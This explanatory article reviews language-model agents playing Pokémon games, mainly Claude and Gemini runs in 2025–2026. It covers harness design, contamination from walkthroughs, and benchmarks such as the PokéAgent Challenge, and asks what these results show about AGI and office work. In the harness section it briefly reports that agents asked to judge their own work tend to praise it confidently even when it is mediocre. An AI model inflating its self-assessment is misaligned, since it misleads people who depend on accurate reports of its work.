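# Game-playing by language-model agents as evidence about AGI and office work

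## What is claimed when game-playing is offered as evidence about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's. Definitions differ, but a loose working definition is a system that can do most non-physical professional work at least as well as people. No single test covers all of that work, so people use narrower tests as evidence. These tests have included games for decades, and since early 2025 AI companies and their critics have paid particular attention to how well general-purpose models play the video game Pokémon.

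The players are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text (and now images) to answer a request or continue a passage. Well-known families include OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. On its own, a language model produces one answer and stops. A language-model agent is the same model run in a loop, where it observes something, chooses an action, sees the result and continues without human input at each step.

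Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), a post about the then-new Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graphed how far successive Claude models got in Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game. The player walks through towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and collects badges by beating eight gym leaders. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the house where the story begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges. Anthropic wrote that it expected the abilities behind this progress to matter "far beyond playing games".

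An Anthropic employee also streamed the game live, and some viewers drew a more pessimistic lesson. In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Julian Bradshaw wrote that a six-year-old would do better. He did not think this refuted forecasts of AGI within two years, but he felt they would need some new paradigm to come true. Claude's play has improved a great deal since. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of predictions made that January, one Claude model finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 and another finished FireRed, a remake, in June. Drawing a conclusion about professional work from either the early failures or the later successes takes several further steps.

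### One turn of the loop

The blogger qingze, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (July 2026), described a very simple version of the loop, with Claude Fable 5 playing a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. Each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes. It wrote brief reasoning and then either pressed buttons or rewrote the notes, using a separate tool for each. The software passed the button presses to the game, waited for the picture to stop changing and took the next screenshot.

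Early on, the model tried to walk north and ran into a ledge. When the next screenshot showed that the character had not got through, the model spent the following turns trying other spots along the ledge. It found a gap, wrote in its notes that ledges can only be crossed downward, and never got stuck on one again. A whole playthrough consists of tens of thousands of these turns, in which the model observes, reasons, acts, sees the result and takes notes. The turns are slow. Bradshaw estimated that ten thousand actions on Anthropic's stream took about a 40-hour working week.

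The notes matter because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and keeps nothing between turns by itself. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the surrounding software has to resend the past actions, instructions and tool descriptions each turn. A long game soon outgrows the window, so every 20 turns qingze's software prompted the model for a summary, discarded the old screenshots, and continued with the summary and the notes. In a separate post on long-running applications, Anthropic reported that models tend to lose coherence on lengthy tasks as the window fills, even before it is full.

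Engineers call this surrounding software the harness. It supplies the model's observations, tools, memory and permitted actions. A minimal harness, like qingze's, gives little beyond the screen, the buttons and a place for notes. The one used in Anthropic's 2025 stream provided more. David Hershey, who built it, told Engadget (*Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, April 2025) that he had given Claude a way to read the game's internal memory, so that a misread screen would confuse it less.

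Take an office task such as reconciling invoices, which means matching suppliers' bills to the payments in a company's accounts. Suppose the harness shows the model an invoice for £1,240 and a payment of £1,200. The model's reasoning is that a credit note might explain the missing £40, so it searches the accounts folder for the supplier's name and finds a credit note for £40. It marks the bill as settled, writes in its notes that this supplier sends credit notes separately, and opens the next invoice.

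Game-playing and office work involve the same loop, with different screens and tools. Anthropic's 2025 post suggests the comparison by introducing the Pokémon run directly after a passage on computer use, in which Claude works through virtual mouse clicks and key presses. One difference is that a ledge stops the character at once, whereas a wrongly matched invoice may cause no trouble until an audit.

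### Why a general model seems to be better evidence than Deep Blue

Computers have beaten people at games for decades without leading to AGI. IBM built Deep Blue for chess, and it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo on Go, first on human games and then on games against itself, and it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Neither program could do office tasks such as matching invoices. A result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With enough effort aimed at one game, a win was likely whether or not the program had any general ability, so these wins were weak evidence of generality, though impressive engineering.

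Anthropic did not build Claude 3.7 Sonnet to play Pokémon. Hershey told Engadget that he wanted to come as close as he could to giving a model a game with no preparation or guidance. He said that programming a route for Claude would only have tested whether it could follow instructions, and Anthropic already knew it could. A commenter on Bradshaw's post argued that AIs trained on a video game often reach superhuman play, so the interesting case is a model without that training. If such a model wins, general ability looks like a much better explanation than it did for Deep Blue.

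Game-playing is also offered as evidence because games take a long time. Dianne Na Penn, who leads research for Anthropic's product team, told The Information that multiple-choice questions cannot show how well a model pursues a goal. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University made a similar argument in a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in January 2026. He said that ordinary benchmarks grade single answers to single questions, while Pokémon tracks decisions and progress over a long period, which is closer to what users now want from AI.

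Winning a game is evidence of general ability only if a model without that ability would be unlikely to win. A harness that does the hard part can make a win likelier, and so can contamination, the presence of a test's content, or of guides to it, in the model's training data. Pokémon is an extreme case of contamination, because people have been writing walkthroughs of it since the 1990s.

qingze found contamination at work in the logs. The instructions told Fable 5 to ignore anything it remembered about Pokémon games and to trust only the screen and its notes. Yet when the model had just picked its first creature, its reasoning already named the creature its rival was about to take and the battle that would follow. It also wrote down an errand, with the city, the person and the object to collect, 141 turns before the game handed over the parcel. qingze concluded that the model was reciting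 the game more than reading it.

That may go a little far. Remembering the plot does not get a character past a ledge, and the model seems to have worked out how to do that from the screen. Knowing the game did not guarantee progress for earlier models either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew the gym leaders and their order, according to Engadget, but still ended one of its better runs going in circles because it did not realise it had to talk to a character called Bill. However, a long game is supposed to test, in large part, whether a model can work out where to go next, so a win by a model that already knows is weaker evidence.

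### Three claims that people run together

Someone who cites a game result may mean that the model has a general ability now, that AI is improving at a certain speed, or that the ability shown in the game will carry over to paid work. These claims need different evidence.

Anthropic's claim about ability, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could "maintain focus and accomplish open-ended goals", describes a general skill that happened to show up in Pokémon. It would count against this claim if the same model, in an equally plain harness, failed at a comparable game that ordinary people can pick up and that came out after the model's training data ended. Planned Obsolescence's harder game forecast comes close to this test. To meet it, an agent must match a top player who has put 50 hours into Slay the Spire 2, a card game recent enough that there is less about it to memorise. The agent gets a similar amount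 of practice, a generic harness and no guides in its training data. As of August 2026, the forecaster judged that no agent had managed it.

Poor play counts against general ability mainly when one can show that other tasks also need the missing skill. Bradshaw thought Claude reasoned well over short stretches, as in battles, but was poor at remembering things and managing several goals. If so, it would probably struggle with any long job. But Hershey blamed much of the trouble on poor vision, and Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, likewise said in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that the difficulty for a language model starts with what the pixels mean. An agent that misreads 1990s pixel art might still read a spreadsheet well. People get stuck too. One commenter on Bradshaw's post remembered being unable, at eight or nine, to get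 out of the same room where Claude 3.0 Sonnet got stuck, which requires standing on the carpet and pressing down.

The claim about speed rests on comparing scores over time, from no badges to three badges to the whole game. The comparison works only if the harness and the way of counting stay the same, and they haven't. Bradshaw himself, in the discussion of *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (May 2026), called the game "not a rigorous benchmark" because a run is too long and expensive, and said that nobody knows for certain how earlier models would do in the newer harness. According to qingze, Anthropic added tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots, but removed a second copy of Claude that used to check the first one's decisions.

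One test is to run an old model in the new harness. If it got about as far as the new model, the rising score would reflect better software around the model. Even with a fixed harness, Pokémon could mislead about how fast models are improving, because the game has bottlenecks. Hershey thought a slightly better model might pick up a tiny set of missing skills and go on to finish the game, which would make a small improvement look large.

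The claim that game-playing skill transfers to paid work has the most money behind it and the least support from the game results themselves. Anthropic has continued to link the two. Its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 used Pokémon FireRed to illustrate the model's vision and the first Slay the Spire to illustrate how well it uses its own notes, in the same list as software engineering and financial analysis. Listing them together does not show that a model that improves at the games will also improve at the analysis. Showing that would take measurements of both across many models. The claim would be weakened if the models that played best were no better than the rest at office tasks, or if agents kept finishing long games while failing paid jobs of similar length.

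Planned Obsolescence gives a small example of what such a gap might look like. The forecaster had given AI about an 80% chance, during 2026, of playing a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, and the same chance of organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Organising a party, with its invitations and caterers, looks much more like office work than playing Pokémon does. By mid-August the game forecast had come true, but the forecaster scored the party as "unclear". AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, a harder task with a 20% forecast. This is one person's scoring, and the forecaster allows that agents might already manage the party if someone paid for the set-up.

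### Which AGI?

How much a game result matters also depends on how AGI is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, has defined it as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Since a system must meet this standard in all of them, a win at one game is almost no evidence of AGI, but a failure can be strong evidence against it. Video game testing is a mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that could not find its way around an unfamiliar game would not qualify.

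Under the looser definition, which requires a model to do most professional work at least as well as people, the same failure is much weaker evidence against AGI. A model could be hopeless at mazes and still do most of what accountants and lawyers do. A failure would be stronger evidence if its cause, such as losing track of a goal over several days, would also impair work in most jobs.

Others care about whether a system can gain ideas for itself instead of copying them. Tsvi takes this view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with another forum writer, Abram. He gives the example of children, who work out what a chair is largely on their own and attach the word afterwards. Poor performance on really novel tasks is among his reasons for doubting that current systems have the makings of a strong mind. By this standard, finishing Pokémon is almost worthless as evidence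 if the model has read the walkthroughs, even with a very thin harness. Working out the rules of a game that nobody has written about would be much stronger evidence.

Planned Obsolescence uses a milestone it calls "parity," which leaves out most occupations. AI reaches parity when the leading AI company would be better off firing all its human technical staff than giving up its AI agents. A system could reach parity while playing Pokémon badly, provided the same weakness did not also spoil its research. Abram argues similarly for short timelines. He says language models need not improve at everything as long as they keep improving at the abilities that speed up AI research, because the others can catch up later. Someone who accepts that argument has little reason to change their forecast when an agent spends a day walking into a cave wall.

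## How well have language models played Pokémon, and where did they fail?

In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice spent about three days getting through Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels and a few opponents near the start of Pokémon Red. Less than a year later Claude Opus 4.5 got through it in about 1,000 turns, and in May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game. Models from Google and OpenAI had already finished Pokémon games in 2025, mostly with more help from their harnesses.

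Developers streamed most of these runs live on Twitch and showed the model's reasoning on screen. Viewers could often see how an agent interpreted its situation just before it made a foolish move, so the failures are more informative than the scores.

### What the game asks of a player

Pokémon Red and Blue are two versions of the same game. Battles are turn-based, and a player mostly has to know which kinds of attack work against which creatures. Claude had trouble mostly between battles.

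The player has to find a way through forests, caves and buildings, some with one-way ledges or floor tiles that send the character sliding. Claude once spent dozens of hours looking for the way out of Cerulean City, found it, and then jumped down a ledge that put it back in the city, as GamesRadar+ reported in *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red is going as well*.

The game also blocks the road until the player has done an errand somewhere else. To enter the third gym, the player gets a ship ticket from a man called Bill, then gets a move called Cut from the ship's captain. A creature that knows Cut can remove the small tree in front of the gym. Some errands only matter many hours later. The player exchanges a set of gold teeth found in the Safari Zone for the move Strength, which is needed to push boulders in Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles.

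Bradshaw said an average person takes 26 hours, based on a website where players report their own completion times. A commenter on his post was extremely doubtful, and Bradshaw accepted that the site is biased towards keen players, though he remembered finishing in about that time as a child. Neither had measurements of children playing alone, so 26 hours is only a rough guide to what a practised young player needs. For comparison, according to Engadget, 1.16 million people took part in a 2014 attempt by typing button presses into a chat box, which took a little over 16 days.

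### The runs

A step in the table is one turn of the loop. The number of button presses per step differs between harnesses and has changed over time, so step counts are only roughly comparable. The hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Blue come from Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The Claude Opus 4 entry comes from Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), a page where viewers bet play money on the run and logged its progress to settle the bets. Most of the other numbers are counts by streamers and viewers.

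| When | Model and game | Harness | Length | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Mar 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Anthropic stream: data from the game's memory, navigation tool, notes, critic | 35,000 steps, perhaps 140 hours | Vermilion City, two badges |
| From Mar 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Same, with a new memory system | Roughly 100,000 steps, including 69 hours around Mt. Moon | Three badges |
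| 28 Mar–2 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Extensive, and changed during the run | 813 hours | Finished |
| From 22 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (newer version), Blue | Extensive, fixed | 406.5 hours | Finished |
| May–Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Red | Anthropic stream, revised | More than 52,000 steps | Celadon City, three badges |
| 2025, after GPT-5's August release | GPT-5, Red | GPT Plays Pokémon stream | 6,470 steps | Finished |
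| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1, Crystal | Fairly minimal, with a small map | 9,454 steps, 108 hours | Finished |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Crystal | Gemini Plays Pokémon stream | About 424 hours | Finished, including the hidden boss |
| Late 2025–Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Red | Anthropic stream, fewer prompts | About 230,000 steps | Victory Road, eight badges |
| From Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Red | Anthropic stream | 30,000 steps to Victory Road, then months there | Victory Road, eight badges |
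| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Anthropic stream, with zoom and stored screenshots | Uncertain | Finished |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Minimal, screenshots only | About 50 hours | Finished |

Gemini first beat Pokémon Blue on a stream by Joel Zhang, an independent developer who was still improving the harness while the model played. The harness gave Gemini a text map and data from the game's memory. It also let the model call on other copies of itself, one for planning routes and one for boulder puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue with a little help*. The second run, with the finished harness, took half as long, but it also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so we can't attribute the whole speedup to the harness.

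OpenAI's models were quicker. GPT-5 won partly by training one creature and neglecting the other five, which TechRadar, in *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, compared to the way young children play. GPT-5.1 took 108 hours to finish Crystal, a longer sequel, only about three times as long as a person needs.

Zhang's race between two models, introduced in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, came closest to a fair comparison. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the hidden boss, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had won only four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory*. The article estimated that Gemini 3 Pro was two to eight times as fast. That range is wide because Gemini 2.5 Pro never finished, and it is based on one run of each model.

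Claude took longer to finish the game, using a plainer harness. Opus 4 got through Rock Tunnel, a cave no earlier Claude model had entered, but no Claude model won a fourth badge until Opus 4.5 did. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a post written by a regular viewer and edited by Bradshaw, reports that Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to finish the game, in May 2026.

The length of that run is less certain. Planned Obsolescence gives about 112,000 steps over several months, but the completion post gives 112,000 as the number of steps Opus 4.5, an older model, spent in one building, the Cinnabar Mansion. The forecaster may have mistakenly used the older model's figure for the winning run.

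Anthropic published a time-lapse video of Fable 5's run but no step count, cost or number of attempts, as qingze pointed out. qingze's own version of the experiment reached the first badge in 1,785 turns, which took about six hours and cost $65.40. At that pace, 50 hours for eight badges and the final battles is believable. But qingze stopped at 2,000 turns, before reaching Mt. Moon and the other places where earlier models lost most of their time.

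### Misreading the screen

Early models could barely make out the picture. In the room where the game begins, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often mistook the bed or a potted plant for the stairs and walked to it, then wandered for 50 to 70 actions before stepping on the real stairs by accident. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (Breunig, 2025) highlights a passage of Google's report about how Gemini did very well on tests with real-world images but struggled with the raw pixels of a Game Boy. The harness had to give the model text extracted from the game's memory instead.

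The worst delay was in Victory Road, a cave where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open the way. Opus 4.5 reached the cave but could not see the switches. Anthropic then released Opus 4.6 and restarted the game. Opus 4.6 reached the cave in 30,000 steps and solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every reachable tile. The later puzzles had too many possible positions for that. After a while, the model's reasoning began to include doubts that there was a switch, and it stayed in the cave for months. Opus 4.7 could see the switches and got through.

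The completion post treats this mainly as a vision problem. A commenter who had watched the runs disagreed. He recalled that Opus 4.6 had noted several times that one tile looked different, and had sometimes suggested it might be a switch. More often it took the tile for an item or a floor decoration, then got distracted by a ladder or went back to bumping into walls. Someone looking for a place to put a boulder should try the odd tile first, so the commenter thought the failure came mostly from poor reasoning and strategy, and partly from weak visual memory.

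I think the commenter is at least partly right, because Opus 4.7 still had trouble after the vision problem was gone. In one puzzle, its notes and stored screenshots both showed a switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

### Forgetting

In Silph Co., an office building in the middle of the game, the player needs a Card Key to open some of the doors. The key lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 arrived after about 29,000 steps. It couldn't keep track of so many floors in its notes, so it searched the same ones again and again for weeks. The key occasionally came into view, but the model dismissed it as a person. It eventually picked up the key, for no reason that viewers could see, after spending more than 50,000 steps in the building.

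Besides poor memory, another cause was that Opus 4.5, according to the completion post, was more convinced than any other Claude that items on the ground were worthless. Forgetting probably sustained that belief. A person who remembered searching every floor would soon run out of places to look and start to wonder about the things they had ignored, but a model that has lost count of its searches never reaches that point. It also has no sense of how long it has been at a task unless its notes record the time.

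Good notes could help a model recover from its mistakes. Opus 4.5 left the gold teeth behind in the Safari Zone, even though it had earlier mentioned the move it would get in exchange for them. Much later it realised that it needed the teeth, and it found its way back quickly by following its notes.

However, the model could delete useful notes. The commenter who had watched Opus 4.6 in Victory Road recalled that it once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files.

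### Holding on to a false belief

Opus 4.5 lost four days because it failed to find a small tree that the player has to cut down to enter the gym in Celadon City. The model associated the move Cut with getting in, but it was looking for an open path, so it circled the top of the gym, testing impassable walls, and once tried to use Cut on the roof. After about 8,000 steps it moved on to another part of the game, the Team Rocket Hideout. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once.

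The same model, with the same vision ability, had failed for days and then succeeded within minutes. This suggests that its expectation of an open path caused much of the failure, though a single success could also have been luck. Viewers saw similar episodes in which Claude walked past a tree in plain view while searching for a path, then noticed the tree on the way back, after it had stopped searching.

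Opus 4.5 also struggled inside the hideout. It was looking for a lift, which it had correctly placed to the right, but the only way forward was over arrow tiles on the left. It reached that spot dozens of times but seemed to notice the arrows fewer than five times. After hours of searching, it mistook a grey wall for the lift, although it had seen the real one earlier.

A false conclusion does more harm once it is in the notes, because the model rereads it every turn. In an extreme case from one of qingze's early runs, a small model wrote in its notes that all movement directions failed, then relied on that note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run. qingze later added an instruction to treat the notes as past guesses.

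*On Getting Unstuck*, an essay prompted by Claude's win, reached much the same diagnosis. Its author asked Opus 4.7 what the episodes had in common, and it answered that Claude wrote down something false and then carried on as if it were true. Opus 4.7 does not remember those runs, so it was presumably relying on other people's accounts, but its answer fits what viewers saw. The essay adds that people do the same thing, but that false beliefs seemed to persist more in Claude, which had almost nothing to check them against except a children's game and its own documents.

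### Repeating a failed plan

In *The Blackout Strategy*, Mills described how Claude 3.7 Sonnet came to lose battles on purpose. Partway through the Mt. Moon cave, all its Pokémon fainted. The game calls this blacking out and returns the player to the last Pokémon Center, a kind of clinic, they visited. Claude's was on the near side of the cave, but it concluded that it had reached the far side. It added Mt. Moon to its list of achievements and, as Bradshaw reported, deleted its notes on the route through.

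Claude then looked for a road to the next town, but there is none on that side of Mt. Moon. The road has the same name on both sides of the cave, which probably added to the confusion. Whenever Claude wandered back into Mt. Moon, it assumed it had gone backwards and reasoned that the quickest way out was to black out again. It then woke up in the clinic, counted this as progress, and resumed its search.

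Claude saved the plan in a separate file and relied on it over its other notes. Even the critic, a copy of Claude that checked its decisions, agreed that Claude had already passed Mt. Moon. By the time Mills wrote, Claude had sacrificed its whole team at least eight times in a row. The critic finally noticed the loop, and Claude reached the next town after 69 hours in the area.

Engadget counted the same trick among Claude's more novel solutions, and it was inventive the first time. But Claude judged the trick by whether it led back to the clinic, which it did every time. Nothing that happened afterwards was clear enough to make Claude question whether the clinic was on the right side of the cave.

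A bored child would have tried something else, if only out of frustration. The friend Bradshaw quoted guessed that Claude would have got ten times further with some human guidance once an hour. But Claude's patience also helped. Viewers repeatedly wrote off Opus 4.5's run, and in the Cinnabar Mansion it never worked out how the switches affected the barriers, but it kept trying and got out after 112,000 steps.

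### What improved from one Claude to the next

The number of steps each model took to get through the Mt. Moon cave is a rough measure of progress. On the run with the blackouts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 16,000 steps from reaching the town before the cave to leaving the cave (around step 5,000 to step 21,496, according to Manifold), including a gym battle. Opus 4.5 took about 1,000 steps in the cave. The harness had changed between the runs, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

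Opus 4.5 improved on earlier models mainly in recognising what was on screen and in using its notes. It recognised doors, gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared, whereas earlier models often could not tell a person from a ball on the ground. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote plenty of notes but seldom seemed to read them. Opus 4.5 read its own instructions and could usually repeat a route once it had written it down. It also noticed sooner when it was going in circles.

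Opus 4.6 made the same progress faster than Opus 4.5, reaching Victory Road in 30,000 steps instead of around 200,000. According to a comparison by Anthropic that qingze relayed, after 14,000 steps Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, was stuck in the second town, while Opus 4.6 had three badges.

Opus 4.7 had better vision than previous Claude models and showed some common sense. It recognized that walking in front of another trainer starts a fight, which previous models had treated as random, and it could avoid those trainers. After narrowly losing the last battle, it bought healing items before trying again. According to the completion post, however, Opus 4.7 was not a big leap over Opus 4.6 or 4.5, and a series of smaller gains had finally added up to a win.

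Opus 4.7 gave up on tactics more quickly, which helped inside a puzzle but also led it to leave puzzles it could have solved and waste time travelling between them. When it had difficulty in Rock Tunnel, which is dark, it left to get a move that lights up caves. A human player would want that move, but Opus 4.7 didn't need it because the harness already marked the tiles it could walk on.

Badge counts make the history look more dramatic than the changes in ability were. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 performed similarly for most of the game, but one finished while the other was stuck in the last cave for months. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, several models made little or no new progress in the story, though they reached the places where models usually got stuck faster.

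### How much the changing harness contributed

For Opus 4.7, Hershey added the zoom and screenshot tools, dropped the critic, and let the model press more buttons in one step. Earlier, he had removed some hints for understanding the picture and a lot of general advice. For Opus 4.5, he had also marked the sliding tiles as obstacles and made the software wait until the character stopped sliding. Both changes made the Team Rocket Hideout easier.

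Opus 4.7 could see the "invisible" switches without zooming in, so the zoom doesn't seem to explain the win, although Hershey probably had those switches in mind when he added it. The stored screenshots helped a little but were not decisive, according to the completion post. In Cerulean City, for example, the model mistook the clinic for a shop because of its blue roof, and a saved screenshot later helped it correct the mistake.

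One commenter thought the extra button presses mattered more. They let Claude run away from random battles in Victory Road in fewer steps, which left more of its context window for the puzzles. They also make the step counts harder to compare. Another commenter suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

The new tools probably reduced the run's recorded length and made it somewhat easier, but the model's own vision got it past the last obstacle. Software can help a model far more than this, as it did in earlier Gemini runs. Gemini later needed less help, and by about March 2026 a Gemini model had finished Pokémon Blue in a harness comparable to Claude's, although it could still write small programs to plan its routes.

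### How good the record is

Nearly every row in the table is a single run, so there are no error bars, and luck can make a large difference. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches Dig, a move for escaping from caves. Earlier Claude models had used Dig when they got confused, which reset the puzzles and destroyed their progress. One commenter on the completion post called discarding the item a lucky break. Another thought it only saved time, because Opus 4.7 had such good notes on the boulder puzzles that it solved them several times.

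Much of the detail comes from fans who watched for hundreds of hours. They remember the funniest moments best, and they qualify several of their stories about Opus 4.6 with "if I recall correctly". The footage is also incomplete. Anthropic's stream went down for several days in June 2025, and during that time Opus 4 finished Rock Tunnel and reached Celadon City. Bettors on Manifold had to infer what had happened in between.

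On the page for his stream, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark, because Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* pointed out during the first run that Zhang was adjusting the harness as the model played. In response to complaints about cheating, Zhang said he improved Gemini's general reasoning and never gave it walkthroughs or hints for particular areas.

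Anthropic might also have trained Claude on Pokémon once the stream became famous, as one commenter suggested after Opus 4.7's win. Another replied that if Anthropic were going to do that, it would surely have done so earlier, and that this looked like the same kind of improvement as before. That seems plausible, but people outside the company can't check it.

Repeating the runs would answer more of these questions than watching them closely. One viewer estimated in 2025 that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs and take perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models to test.

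## How much of a win belongs to the model and how much to the software around it?

A change of harness can move a score as much as a new model can. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same day in September 2026. To separate the two effects, a tester has to run several models in the same harness or one model in several harnesses. The Pokémon streams included neither kind of test, except for Zhang's race between two Gemini models. Researchers have since run both kinds, though mostly on short stretches of the game.

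### What a harness can supply

Each part of a Pokémon harness removes or reduces a particular difficulty.

| What the harness supplies | What the model no longer has to do by itself |
|---|---|
| Position, team and nearby tiles, read from the game's memory | Recognise them in the picture |
| A text map | Remember the layout of places it has left |
| Pathfinding | Plan a route around walls and ledges |
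| A list of legal moves | Think of possible actions and turn them into button presses |
| Goals in order | Work out which errand comes next |
| A second model as critic | Notice that it is stuck, or that it has not finished what it thinks it has |
| Saved notes and summaries | Keep old facts in a full context window |

Some parts of the harness replace the model altogether for part of the game. Pathfinders often use A*, a standard algorithm that finds a short route across a grid. Once the harness has read the grid from the game's memory, A* can run without a language model, so getting through a cave this way is no evidence that the model can navigate. Giving the model a list of goals helps it even more, much as having memorised a walkthrough would help a player.

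Other parts of the software help only if the model uses them well. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that in Silph Co., a small text label marked the Card Key's location as containing a person or an item, but Opus 4.5 still mostly failed to notice it. Critics also make mistakes, like the one that wrongly agreed Claude had passed Mt. Moon. There is still good reason to use a critic, because Anthropic found that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre.

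### Claude's harness beside Gemini's

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, compared the best-known Pokémon harnesses as they stood around mid-2025. With some details from the streams added, the Claude and Gemini harnesses differed like this:

| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the game's memory | Location, walkable tiles, state of the team | Positions of objects, properties of tiles, where the player can walk |
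| Memory | Summaries and notes in files | Notepad, text map, markers on the map |
| Finding a route | A pathfinding tool | A copy of Gemini that planned routes |
| Boulder puzzles | No dedicated helper | A copy of Gemini for these puzzles |
| Writing its own tools | No | Yes, it could write and run programs |
| Extra training on the game | None known | None known |

Claude's harness was plainer, but it still gave the model a pathfinder and information about where it could walk. Karten and colleagues describe the harness as a simple loop with no way for the model to evaluate its own decisions, but the early runs included a critic.

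In the run of about March 2026, Gemini's harness no longer had the map, the tile data or the two specialised copies of Gemini. The newer model evidently did not need these aids, which Zhang had once thought worth building, but nobody knows whether the 2025 model could have finished without them.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues ran a competition in 2025 to replace these one-off comparisons with a common test, and more than 100 teams took part. On one track, agents fought Pokémon battles against each other. On the other, they raced through the opening of Pokémon Emerald, a 2004 game, to the first gym leader.

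The organisers described every system by what it observes, which tools it has, how it remembers, how it gets feedback on its actions, and whether it received further training for the task. They then ran several models in their own harness and tried common coding harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, on the same race.

The organisers' elaborate harness had a central model that kept a route plan and called on other models to fight battles, solve gym puzzles, diagnose why it was stuck and check whether a goal was really complete. The harness also included A* pathfinding and a store of discoveries. The organisers left out access to Pokémon wikis because the agent sometimes played worse with it, finding contradictory advice or following advice meant for another version of the game.

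| Player in the Emerald race | Method | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | | 0:18 |
| Heatz, first place | Model-written scripts turned into a trained network | 0:40 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners, second | Network trained on the game | 1:15 |
| Average human players | | 1:22 |
| anthonys, third | Language model with A* | 1:29 |
| Deepest, fifth | Language model with tools and a guidebook | 2:04 |
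| Gemini 3 Flash | Organisers' harness | About 2:24 on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Organisers' harness | 6:25 to 20:45 |

The last two rows show how much the model matters, since both models used the same harness and one took several times as long as the other. The harness mattered too. Runs in the coding harnesses tended to lose track of their progress, even with models that finished in the organisers' harness. But the organisers were comparing their own product with tools built for programming, so one would expect theirs to do better at Pokémon.

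The race also favoured fast players because the game kept running while the agent thought, whereas the famous streams paused it. Deepest took three times as long as Heatz but needed only 649 actions, compared with Heatz's 1,608. A slow, careful agent would look much better in an office, where taking a few minutes to think about an invoice is usually fine.

The organisers reported that the best general models completed effectively 0% of the race without a harness. This is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds, because the organisers count memory as part of the harness, and a model with no record of its last few moves has no information about which doors it has already tried. The models were also older. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) later tested a range of models playing Pokémon Blue from screenshots in OpenCode, a general coding harness. Three reached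 the first badge: Claude Opus 5 in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames.

At the Game Boy's speed of roughly 60 frames a second, Opus 5 needed about 45 minutes of game time and the record holder about 11. The results do not contradict each other, because Blue and Emerald are different games, but by October 2026 a model no longer needed a harness built for Pokémon to get through the opening. The threefold gap between the three models must come from the models themselves, luck, or how well each model suited OpenCode.

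Fujinuma and colleagues also tested how starting from a working solution affects an agent. On one level of a platform game, they gave six models a slow sequence of button presses that completed the level, and let them edit and replay it. Every model's final time was within 12% of the original sequence's. When the models had to find a route themselves, five of the six finished the level about four to five times as fast, but the sixth, GLM 5.2, never reached the goal. So a harness that supplies a plan can help a weaker model finish a task but make a stronger one slower.

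### Programs that play one game

No agent that relied on a language model took any of the 16 places in the battling track's final tournaments. Thirteen places went to teams that built on the organisers' networks, which were trained on millions of human and computer battles. The other three went to an independently trained network and to Foul Play, a program that searches through possible moves and replies. Foul Play won one of the two tournaments, beating its last opponent 50–14.

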